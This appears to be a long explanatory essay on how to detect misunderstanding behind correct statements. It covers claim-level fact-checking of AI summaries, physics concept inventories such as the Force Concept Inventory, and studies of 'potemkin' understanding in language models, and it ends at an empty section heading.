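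DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 26% to 73% of the medical abstracts they summarised, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from those of the original texts. Across the models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so asking for accuracy is not a dependable fix.

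Peters and Chin-Yee's 73% includes changes that may be reasonable, such as "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase", so it is not an error rate. It also includes changes from a description to a recommendation, which could be more serious.

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports a similar problem with GPT-5, which often overstated the strength of evidence. One question was whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. The model correctly noted that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but it still wrongly answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". The study gives examples of such cases but doesn't count them.

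### Could a better list of claims solve the problem?

Defenders of claim-by-claim grading can reasonably reply that the method is sound and the lists of claims were just incomplete. If a reader comes away with a false belief, someone can write that belief down as a sentence, and a grader can check it like any other. The biography of Hemming implies "the historian John Hemming studied physics at Magdalen", the story of Mr B implies "the antibiotic caused the rash", and the report on Ms A implies "Ms A probably has the disease". Once these sentences are on the list, the grader fails them for the right reason.

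Some recent systems already extract more than the text states. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations of time, cause and comparison that a sentence leaves out, and adds what the sentence presupposes. It uses a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, so a leading model could presumably do much better. *CLATTER* (2025) has the checker evaluate atomic claims both singly and in combination. Yi's finding that models can often predict a reader's conclusion also supports the reply.

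Checking can be very reliable once the implied claim is stated explicitly. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed accounts using a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. "Ms A probably has the disease" can also be checked by arithmetic, so a program given the report's figures could refute it immediately.

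So the reply is right that a grader can, in principle, check any misunderstanding someone has put into words, but the hard part is finding the right words to check.

One way to find errors that arise from combinations of true claims would be to check every combination. A text with 40 claims has 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three, and about 1.1 trillion combinations of two or more claims. VeriScore makes roughly 60 calls and searches in 100 seconds. At that speed, with one call per combination, the pairs would take about 22 minutes and the groups of three would take about four and a half hours. Checking every combination would take around 58,000 years, and each extra claim would double that time.

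Competent readers consider only the few combinations of claims that matter, since most suggest nothing. A model could do the same, so the number of combinations rules out only an exhaustive search. But to pick out the combinations that matter, the model has to read the text as a whole and know something about the subject. It is then doing much of what a whole-answer grader does, and the list of claims mainly records what it found.

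Even an exhaustive search would need more than the original claims. If two claims are each true, they are also true together, so combining them reveals nothing new unless the pair carries a further assumption, such as that both are about the same John Hemming. The error in the report on Ms A is in a conclusion the reader adds, and one combination of claims can suggest several such conclusions.

CLATTER's instructions only partly address this problem. They tell the checker to look for support or contradiction for combinations of components, but the final rule counts a claim as supported if the document supports all its components. A checker that followed this rule would pass the first four lines about Ms A. *SoK* found no criterion in the work it surveyed that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth, and it notes that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the text implies.

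Omissions are hard to check for a different reason. The implied claim is easy to write because it is nearly always that the text leaves out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion. But checking that claim could require almost anything known about the subject. The methods for news depend on a fuller source because it narrows the search.

Implied claims also depend on who is reading. *Generics in science communication* had 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees and two models rate sentences such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". One question was how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with laypeople's ratings of unqualified sentences like this one, biomedical researchers' were about half a point lower, ChatGPT-5's were a quarter of a point higher and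 DeepSeek's were half a point higher. That puts DeepSeek about a full point above the biomedical researchers. A model that writes out what a sentence implies could therefore write a broader claim than a biomedical researcher would infer, and then reject a sentence that would not have misled her.

A grader can deal with some of this by specifying the reader in advance. D-FActScore assumes a reader with no prior knowledge, and Chiang and Lee's annotators largely agreed on how many people each text seemed to describe. Questions of blame are harder. Park and colleagues each relabelled 50 cases on which their two judges had disagreed. The three researchers agreed unanimously in 13 of the 32 cases where the dispute was over whether there was a distortion at all, but in only 2 of the 18 where it was over whether the narrator's perspective justified the change. These cases were chosen to be difficult,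 and the problem is probably smaller for technical reports, which often have a more definite reader, such as a doctor who must decide on treatment. Even then, the doctor and the patient may need different lists.

Finally, even if a grader finds the false implication, the score barely drops when every claim has equal weight. Forty true claims and one false implied claim give a factual precision of 40/41, or 98%, however serious the error is. The grader would need to give the implied claim more weight or report it separately.

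The reply works best for short texts, such as the report on Ms A, that have one obvious conclusion and a clear way to test it. A model could write "Ms A probably has the disease" without detecting the error, and the arithmetic would then expose it. The reply works much less well for a long research report, where the dangerous conclusion may depend on an assumption in the methods, a result twenty pages later and a caveat that the report never mentions.

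### Which errors the repairs cover

The existing repairs cover the five kinds of conceptual error very unevenly:

| Kind of error | Repair | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about different things presented as one | D-FActScore | People who share a name; in principle, other mix-ups where all the claims in a group should have the same source |
| Wrong order or cause | DoveScore, or extraction that restores missing relations | Some wrong orders, and false causes that the extractor makes explicit |
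| Decisive omission or misplaced emphasis | Comparison with a fuller text | Some missing facts, mostly in news; little on emphasis |
| Rule applied outside its range | Comparison of a summary's wording with the original | Conclusions that have become broader, though not whether the evidence justifies them |
| Inference that does not follow | Writing out and checking implied claims | Inferences that the extractor thinks to write down |

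The first kind can be repaired most completely because the grader only has to identify which claims seem to be about the same thing. For the last three kinds, the grader often needs enough subject knowledge to recognise what is missing, where a finding stops applying, or which conclusion a reader is likely to draw.

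## How does science education find misunderstanding behind correct answers?

To spot a false implication, a grader needs to know which wrong conclusions people tend to draw. Physics teachers have been collecting these conclusions since around 1980, because their students kept reciting laws correctly but getting easy questions about them wrong.

The best-known case is Newton's third law. When two objects push or pull on each other, the forces are equal in strength and opposite in direction. Hestenes (1998) reported in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* that nearly 80% of students in a typical university physics course could state this law when the course began, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

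The two figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't mean the students got worse. Nearly 80% could state the law, while the 15% comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test with questions about collisions and pushes in everyday language. Hestenes, a physicist at Arizona State University, gives both figures as an illustration in a reply to a critic, but doesn't say how many students there were or what counted as full understanding, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a claim-by-claim grader would have passed the statements of nearly 80% of those students.

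### Building a concept inventory

The Force Concept Inventory is the model for a type of test called a concept inventory. Its wrong options, or distractors, come from research on what students believe, whereas a teacher writing an ordinary multiple-choice test usually makes up plausible ones.

Researchers start with open questions because nobody can list students' wrong ideas in advance. They describe a simple situation, ask students to explain what will happen and why, and catalogue the wrong explanations. Each common wrong idea becomes a distractor (a wrong option in a multiple-choice question), preferably in the students' own words. Experts then have to agree on the right answer, and interviews have to confirm that students read the question as intended and pick each option for the expected reason. Teachers who use the test look at which wrong options students chose as well as the total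 score.

About half of the Force Concept Inventory comes from a 1985 test, according to PhysPort, a website about physics tests for teachers. The developers based that earlier test on students' open-ended answers and tried it out on more than 1,000 people. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) contains 29 questions with five options each and a table linking the wrong options to 28 misconceptions. Swackhamer, a high-school teacher, interviewed 20 students about their choices, and their explanations were predictable and closely resembled those from earlier interviews.

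The same approach would work for readers of the report on Ms A. A question about her chance of being ill could offer 99%, 95%, 2% and 0.1%. Someone who picks 99% has probably fallen for the inverse fallacy. Someone who picks 95% probably subtracted the false-alarm rate from 100%, and someone who picks 0.1% probably ignored the test result. These explanations are guesses until somebody interviews people who chose each option.

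### The truck and the car

Item 2 of the 1992 test describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. Here are the options, in shortened form, with the belief that Hestenes and his co-authors associate with each:

| Option | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| A. The truck exerts more force on the car than the car does on the truck | Greater mass means greater force |
| B. The car exerts more force on the truck | None assigned |
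| C. Neither exerts a force, and the car is simply in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
| D. Only the truck exerts a force | Greater mass means greater force |
| E. The two forces are equal | Newton's third law |

Acceleration is force divided by mass, so if the truck has ten times the car's mass, equal forces give the car ten times the truck's acceleration. Option A is tempting because the car is damaged much more, but students who choose it misunderstand why. Hestenes and his co-authors trace the mistake to the idea that an interaction is a fight that the stronger side wins.

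Before the course, 21% of students in regular physics classes at Arizona high schools chose the correct answer, E, and 73% chose A. Guessing among five options would also produce a score of about 20%, but the guesses would have been spread over all the options, so the concentration on A suggests that the students weren't just guessing. After the course, 33% were right and 66% still chose A.

Students can learn to answer the question correctly. In an honours class taught by Malcolm Wells, who co-wrote the test, correct answers rose from 17% to 90%.

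Tracking which distractors students choose can also reveal changes that don't show in the total score. On item 11, one student pushes another with his feet while both sit in office chairs. Before the course, many of the Arizona students thought that only the one who pushes exerts a force. Afterwards, the most common mistake was to think that both exert a force but the heavier one exerts more. Hestenes and colleagues call this "progress", in quotation marks. The answer is still wrong, but a teacher would need to correct a different belief.

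### The scores in 1992

More than 1,500 high-school students and more than 500 university students took the test for the 1992 paper. These are some of the average scores:

| Group | Students | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 612 | 27% | 48% |
| Arizona high schools, honours | 118 | 33% | 56% |
| Wells's honours class | 30 | 42% | 78% |
| Arizona State University, regular | 139 | 52% | 63% |
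| Harvard University, regular | 186 | Not given | 77% |

Hestenes and colleagues regard 80% as the score at which someone reliably thinks in Newtonian terms, and about 60% as the minimum for solving problems effectively. No group in the table averages 80%. These cut-offs are the test developers' own judgements. The comparison between teachers is weakened by the fact that Wells helped write the test, although he took care not to teach to it. His class also had only 30 students, whom he described as highly motivated.

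Some misunderstandings lasted into graduate school. Hestenes interviewed 16 students who were starting graduate courses in mechanics and found three who clearly didn't understand Newton's third law. All three could recognise and correct their mistakes when he guided them with questions.

### Solving problems without understanding them

*Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) may help explain why physics exams didn't expose the problem. Kim and Pak studied students in Korea who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the familiar misunderstandings. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

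Eric Mazur found the same thing in his classroom at Harvard. He had been teaching introductory physics since 1984 and thought it was going well. In 1990 he read the Arizona research, didn't believe it applied to his students, and gave them the test. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007), he recalls a student asking whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things".

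Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam in the spring of 1991. One was a standard numerical problem that required setting up and solving two equations. The other required no calculation, only a basic grasp of what happens when someone closes a switch. About half of the students (52%) got scores on the two questions that were within three points of each other. Another 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual question and only 9% did worse on the numerical one, although most physicists would expect the numerical problem to be harder. Some students got full marks on the calculation and zero on the other question.

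More than 40% of the class thought that closing the switch would leave the current through the battery unchanged. Many of them solved the numerical problem anyway. The standard method is to write an equation for each loop of the circuit and solve the equations together, which a student can do without understanding where the current goes.

The students may have done worse on the conceptual question partly because they had practised numerical problems more. If so, their marks on the numerical problem reflected practice, and Mazur had been reading them as evidence of understanding. He saw the same pattern in many similar pairs of questions that semester.

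Understanding seems to help students calculate, though calculation does little for their understanding. After Mazur switched to having students answer conceptual questions and argue about them with their neighbours, he reused his 1985 final exam, and the new class did better than the 1985 class had.

### When the test itself gives credit for wrong reasons

A concept inventory can also give credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. In Swackhamer's interviews, students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option for it, but students who lacked the concept chose the right option fairly often. Scores are therefore more likely to overstate understanding than to understate it. Hestenes and colleagues conclude that a score should be treated as an upper limit on understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80%. Hake (1998), who compiled results from many courses, likewise thought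 most physicists would accept a low score as evidence that a student lacks the basic concepts.

Item 19 clearly failed to test whether students know how several forces on one object combine. Before the course, 65% of the regular Arizona students got it right, but the mistaken idea that the strongest force wins leads to the same answer. The physicist David Griffiths had criticised the item for the opposite reason, arguing that a good student could defend any of the options and so lose the mark unfairly. Hestenes replied that he had found no sign in his interviews or data of anyone who understood the concept getting it wrong. The developers eventually dropped the item, which lowered scores slightly.

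Items 13 and 14 are more instructive. Both describe a small car pushing a broken-down truck along a road. In item 13 the car is still speeding up, and in item 14 it has reached a constant speed. The forces between car and truck are equal in both cases, but these are the shares of students who said so after their courses:

| Group | Speeding up | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 19% | 64% |
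| Harvard University, regular | 57% | 91% |

A teacher who used only item 14 would conclude that most of the Arizona students and nearly all of the Harvard students understood the third law. The students are probably remembering a different rule, that the forces on an object moving at constant speed cancel out. That rule is about all the forces on a single object, whereas the third law is about a pair of forces on two different objects. Students who confuse the two will answer correctly when the truck moves at constant speed but incorrectly when it accelerates. Hestenes heard this confusion from the graduate students he interviewed.

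One way to catch a hidden misconception is to choose a case in which the misconception and the correct concept lead to different answers. Another is to ask students why they chose their answer. David Treagust developed the two-tier test for this in the 1980s. Students choose an answer and then a reason for it, and they get the mark only if both are right.

In a two-tier version of the truck-and-car question, students who chose equal forces might see these reasons:

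- The two forces belong to one interaction, so they are always equal.
- The vehicles were travelling at the same speed.
- The forces have to cancel out because both vehicles stop.

Only the first reason would earn the mark. Guessing is also less likely to succeed, because with five answers and three reasons, someone who picks at random has a 1 in 15 chance of getting both right, compared with 1 in 5 for the answer alone. A wrong answer with the right reason may just mean that the student misread the question.

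Two-tier tests have a weakness because students still choose their reasons from a fixed list. A student may recognise the textbook phrase without being able to use it, and one whose real reason isn't listed has to pick the nearest one. Some researchers add a third question about confidence, much as Hefter and his co-authors did with the diagnosis problems.

A tester could expose a doctor who has only memorised the 2% for Ms A by asking why the figure is 2%, or by asking about a patient who already has symptoms.

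The meaning of a distractor can also depend on who takes the test. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg, using the current 30-item version. Among students with the same estimated skills, such as working with vectors, 14 of the 30 items gave substantially different results in the two countries. The researchers think this reflects real differences in how the students reason, though language or schooling might contribute. Whatever the cause, a test developed with one group needs checking again with another, and presumably even more so when the test taker is an AI system.

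### What is a misconception?

Concept inventories work best if students have definite wrong ideas that they apply from one question to the next. Researchers disagree about whether students have such ideas.

Stella Vosniadou thinks that many wrong ideas belong to a fairly coherent rival theory. In the early 1990s, she and William Brewer interviewed young children about the shape of the Earth. Some pictured a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, which let them accept what adults had told them and still believe that the ground is flat. Such a child correctly says that the Earth is round, and the error appears only when an interviewer asks where people live or where you would end up if you kept walking in a straight line.

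If Vosniadou is right, a few well-chosen questions about consequences should identify the theory someone holds, and a catalogue of common theories should cover most people. But the method of questioning seems to matter. When Gavin Nobes and others had children choose among ready-made models of the Earth, they found much less consistency than Vosniadou and Brewer had.

Michelene Chi traces these misunderstandings to how people categorise a concept. Students may think of electric current as a substance that a light bulb uses up, or of force as something stored inside a moving object. Hestenes and colleagues describe the second idea in their own students, who talk as if a ball held a supply of "go power" the way a car holds petrol. If a student puts force in the wrong category, correcting one statement at a time won't help much, because the student will keep making new errors based on that category.

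On Chi's view, a tester should look for the same mistake across several topics and listen for words like "store", "use up" and "run out". Wording alone is weak evidence, though, because physicists often say that current "flows" and can still do the calculation.

Andrea diSessa and David Hammer think people have many small intuitions, such as "more effort gives more result" or "closer means stronger", and that the situation determines which of them comes to mind. They doubt that students have anything as organised as a theory. "Closer means stronger" works well for a campfire but fails when someone uses it to explain summer by saying that the Earth is nearer to the sun. Because the intuition is wrong only in some situations, it makes little sense to ask whether a person has the misconception without specifying the situation.

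This view makes testing the most difficult. A right answer in one setting is weak evidence that the student will answer correctly in the next, and a student may answer wrongly only because the wording triggered the wrong intuition. A tempting distractor could even cause the error it is meant to detect.

The same students answered items 13 and 14 very differently, depending on whether the truck was accelerating. This seems to support diSessa and Hammer, but a student who consistently applied the wrong rule that the forces are equal only at constant speed would give the same two answers. The predictable explanations in Swackhamer's interviews fit Vosniadou's view better. The 1992 paper falls between the two views, since it treats the inventory as a probe of "belief systems" but also describes commonsense ideas about motion as vague and dependent on the situation.

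Different topics may well fit different theories, but a tester doesn't have to know which theory fits before starting. Asking about the same concept in several settings will expose both a consistent wrong theory and a patchy set of intuitions, and it takes only a few more questions. Relying on one setting is safe only if Vosniadou is right and the tester has already found the question that separates the student's wrong theory from the correct one.

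### Knowing the subject and knowing the mistakes

People who know a subject well don't necessarily know how others misunderstand it. Philip Sadler and colleagues tested teachers for both kinds of knowledge in *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013). They gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 middle-school science teachers and 9,556 of their students over a school year. According to *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, the teachers also had to predict which wrong answer students would choose most often.

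Robelen (2013) reported in *Education Week* that 12 of the 20 questions had a wrong answer based on a common misconception. On questions without a popular wrong answer, students learned more if their teacher knew the right one. When there was a popular wrong answer, knowing the right one wasn't enough, and classes improved much more if the teacher could also identify the misconception. Sadler told the Harvard Gazette (2013) that teachers' knowledge was very important for material considered factual, since teachers couldn't pass on facts they didn't know.

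The study doesn't prove that knowing the misconceptions caused the improvement, because teachers who can predict mistakes may also run a class better or listen more. But the study does separate two kinds of knowledge that are easy to treat as one, and someone checking a text for misleading implications needs both.

Expertise can even make common mistakes harder to see. *Performance of Graduate Students at Identifying Introductory Physics Students' Difficulties* (2016) had physics graduate students predict how beginners would misread graphs of motion. They scored 61% at identifying moderately common difficulties but only 48% on the most common ones. In discussions afterwards, some said they hadn't expected beginners to have certain difficulties. Hestenes and colleagues noticed that few physicists can remember ever believing the misconceptions. Mazur suspects this is why students who have only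 just understood something can sometimes explain it better than their teacher.

### Language models that read students' explanations

Written explanations can reveal misconceptions that nobody thought to include as answer options. Until recently, these explanations were hard to use because a person had to read every one.

In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) removed the options from three multiple-choice questions about energy and momentum and had about 1,100 university students write answers with reasons. GPT-4o marked the answers, and a person marked a random sample of 231. GPT-4o marked 33%, 27% and 45% of answers to the three questions as fully correct, and the person marked 34%, 30% and 45% as fully correct.

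Averages can hide disagreements about individual students, so Savage and Rebello also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.74, 0.65 and 0.89 for the three questions, which is good but leaves a fair number of disagreements.

Some students had the right answer for the wrong reason. One question compared a bullet that bounces off a steel block with a bullet that sticks in a wooden one. A student correctly wrote that the steel block would move faster, but thought that momentum was not conserved when the bullet hit the wood. Momentum is conserved in both collisions. This student would probably have got the multiple-choice version right.

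GPT-4o also sorted the mistakes into categories. For the bullet question, it put 34% of all answers under "misapplying collision type", an error that none of the original distractors covered. This could be very useful to people who write concept inventories, but the human grader checked only whether answers were correct, not whether the categories made sense. At least one label looks doubtful. A student wrote that a problem required both the energy and momentum principles, and the model put the answer under "omission of energy conservation" because the answer didn't explain how to use them. That category included 37% of the answers to the question, and some of those students may have understood the physics but left out the explanation.

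*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) is solely about detecting flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Its data are 20,964 short explanations students gave for their answers to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Experts had labelled 343 of these explanations (1.6%) as flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

One of the questions was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8, then put a minus sign in front because the numbers are negative, which gives the right answer, −3. The same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions, and in both a common faulty method happened to produce the right number. Question writers can often prevent this by trying known mistakes on their questions and changing the numbers if a mistake gives the right answer.

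Small models trained on thousands of these answers recognised wrong answers almost perfectly but found fewer than 58% of the hidden misconceptions. They seem to have learned that a right answer means good reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable general model, found 84% without this training, and wrongly flagged about 6% of students whose reasoning was sound.

Hidden misconceptions are so rare that false alarms outnumber real finds even at those rates, as in Ms A's screening test. Imran and Bulathwela put the ratio at about 4.3 to 1. Their estimate appears to include students with wrong answers, whom an answer key would already have caught. Among right answers alone, the same rates imply about 2.6 false alarms for each real find, so most flags would still be mistakes.

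In a follow-up study, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) let models express doubt. For each correct answer, the model could label the student's reasoning as clear, flawed, or too briefly explained to judge. It also received a description of the reasoning that a good answer should contain. Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, detected 51 of 61 hidden misconceptions and marked another 7 as unclear. But it also labelled the reasoning of about 400 of the 2,221 students who had reasoned soundly as flawed, roughly 8 for every misconception it detected. Without the description of good reasoning, it detected just as many misconceptions, but the share of sound reasoning it labelled as flawed rose from 18% to 25%.

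Eight false alarms for each misunderstanding found would be unworkable if every flag went to a teacher, but they matter much less if the system just asks the student another question, which is reasonable teaching practice anyway. Imran and Bulathwela propose giving the student either a new problem on which the suspected mistake would produce a wrong answer, such as (−5) − (−8), or a question about the step they left out. They had the model write follow-up questions for seven cases, but no students have answered them yet.

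Other projects use models to identify misconceptions from tutoring conversations or quiz answers. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), one model suggests possible misconceptions, a search step keeps those closest to the conversation, and another model ranks them. With extra training on the task, these models could beat larger commercial ones. In *What Don't You Understand?* (Parker and Zavala-Cerna, 2026), a model described medical students' likely misconceptions using quiz questions, their wrong answers and lecture transcripts from online courses with 3,802 enrolments. Subject experts rated the descriptions as excellent. Because this method relies mostly on common wrong answers, it will miss misconceptions that lead to right ones.

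The same difficulty arises when an AI system writes the explanations. In their first paper, Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 400 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, each with a reasoning error that people had marked. Gemini detected the error in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but in only 83% of those with a correct one.

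## Do tests of understanding made for people work on AI systems?

The Force Concept Inventory needs only 30 questions because students misunderstand force in a limited number of ways. An AI system that misunderstood it in some other way might avoid every distractor and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues made this argument formally, then looked for such cases in language models.

### Why short exams work for people

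Their main example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. People get haikus wrong in very few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every poem, so a teacher can find it with a question or two.

In the formal version, X is the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as a valid (1) or invalid (0) use of the concept. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.

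A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which this holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who judges every text in S correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it judges every text in S correctly but misjudges some text outside S. Each text it misjudges is called a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages.

Suppose that people only ever have the first three interpretations in this table:

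| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 5-8-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| The middle line has eight syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three lines will do | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, except for poems about Tuesdays | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people who understand haikus will reject it. A model with the bizarre interpretation in the last row would also reject it and pass the exam, but it would get the Tuesday poem wrong, which makes that poem a potemkin.

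Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models if the set of ways models can misunderstand a concept (F_l) is the same as the set of ways people can (F_h). Strictly, it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. We can't tell from this argument whether models have such misunderstandings, so the rest of the work is experimental.

### Defining a concept and using it

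The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They got 94.2% of the definitions right.

The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples (does this post show the sunk cost fallacy?), generated new examples that met extra conditions, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. Random guessing gives the right answer to a yes-or-no classification half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the classification task only, so that 1 means chance level.

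| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Classifying has the highest potemkin rate, but the models actually made the fewest mistakes on it.

The averages combine subjects with very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game. Some of those games were hard to construct. One type of prompt required a payoff table in which a player's equilibrium strategy picks the first action with a specified probability, and a model that understands equilibrium could still fail through bad algebra. Each model constructed at most nine games, so the rates for individual models are rough. Of the 791 editing answers, 630 were about game theory, so the 0.40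 for editing mostly reflects game theory.

### Models that mark their own answers

A second procedure needs no human labels:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a subtly wrong version of the answer.
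4. In a separate query, the same model grades these answers.

A potemkin is any case where the grade differs from the expected one. In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but disagreed with this answer when grading it. The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

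Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, so the model has made a mistake. If it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake. This reasoning works less well for misunderstandings than for mistakes in general, because the rate would also rise with a slip in arithmetic, an ambiguous question, or an answer that was meant to be "subtly wrong" but was actually right.

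They also ran a simpler check, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the longer procedure, with 33% unexpected grades against 23%. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out this pattern in reasoning models and asks for an explanation. Reasoning models may write harder questions or grade more strictly, in which case the longer procedure would penalize them for being thorough.

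### Objections to the experiment

The LessWrong critique's main complaint is that a definition is a poor keystone, because students memorise definitions all the time without being able to use them. The physics students who could state Newton's third law without understanding it support this, so a correct statement of the law is clearly not a keystone for people either. It would be wrong to treat every gap between defining and applying as something that only a machine could show. (GPT-4o's trouble with the ABAB rhyme scheme does seem stranger than anything the physics students did.)

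Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it gave a correct definition and several correct classifications, then looked at ten further classifications. The extra requirements improved the later results only modestly, so a model that had defined a concept and used it correctly a few times was still not very dependable. This is better evidence than the headline rates, though it covers only classification.

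The paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would supposedly not make, but no group of people did the same tasks for comparison. The LessWrong critique's guess is that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time. The critique also halves all of the rates to undo the doubling, but the rates for generating and editing were never doubled, so its 20% for those tasks should be 40%.

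The labels are another weak point, mainly for psychological biases. Models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through a freelancing site labelled the posts, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. Deciding whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" takes judgement, unlike counting syllables. The models' error rates were 31% to 41% on these posts and 9% to 27% in game theory. Debatable labels may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

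Even near-perfect definitions may overstate how well the models understand the terms. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, and all the models accepted the same 69 false ones. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted the condition that the failure be in the primary component. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. They apparently filled in the missing condition from what they had learned and did not detect the omission. A human expert reading quickly might do the same, but this is a problem in a grader that is supposed to catch omissions.

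### Has the gap narrowed?

The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on current models, so there is no direct evidence of how large the gap is now. The gap has probably narrowed, because models have become much better at nearly everything the experiment required.

It is less clear whether the gap has closed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related weakness. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as a piece of text. That comparison is from 2024, so it too is limited evidence about the newest systems.

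Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a reason to expect some unevenness even in good models. Research on the internal workings of language models finds many mechanisms operating in parallel, some sound and some crude. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced each day. Each day's jurors read the notes left for them and add their own, and the last group delivers a single verdict. On this view, the mechanisms that produce a good explanation of a concept may not be the ones that control the answer when the model applies it. A model can even answer wrongly when one of its mechanisms follows a sound procedure, because other mechanisms outweigh it.

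So a model that produces a potemkin might have the concept but fail to use it. Whether it has or lacks the concept makes no difference to Ms A, who gets the same bad advice either way. It matters more to a developer, who may only need to get the model to use a procedure it already has.

Queloz and Beckmann think that being good at explaining is a largely reliable sign of other competence in people, but not in models. The example of the physics students suggests that this overestimates people, at least in subjects they have learned for an exam.

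### Scores on concept inventories

Physics teachers have tried their own tests on AI models. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 inventories, with translations into up to 35 languages, and submitted each screenshot three times. GPT-4o averaged 71% on the English versions, with scores on individual tests from 27% to 97%. In about 69% of the comparisons they could make, it beat the published average for undergraduates who had taken a course in the subject.

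A low score is good evidence that a student lacks a concept, but with a model, evaluators first have to rule out that it misread the question. On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish but 20% in Punjabi, which is what guessing would give. It probably did worse in Punjabi because it couldn't read the questions well enough, not because it lacked the concept of force. It also had trouble with images, answering 81% of text-only questions correctly but only 49% of those that required it to interpret an image.

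In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) gave 15 models from mid-2025 a set of 102 questions from four tests. Nearly all the questions depended on images, and the models scored from 21% to 76%. One of the tests, on optics, normally asks students to give a reason for each answer and to say how confident they are in both. Polverini and Gregorcic left those parts out because they were comparing performance and cost, so the scores include any right answers that the models reached by bad reasoning.

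### Questions that models may have seen before

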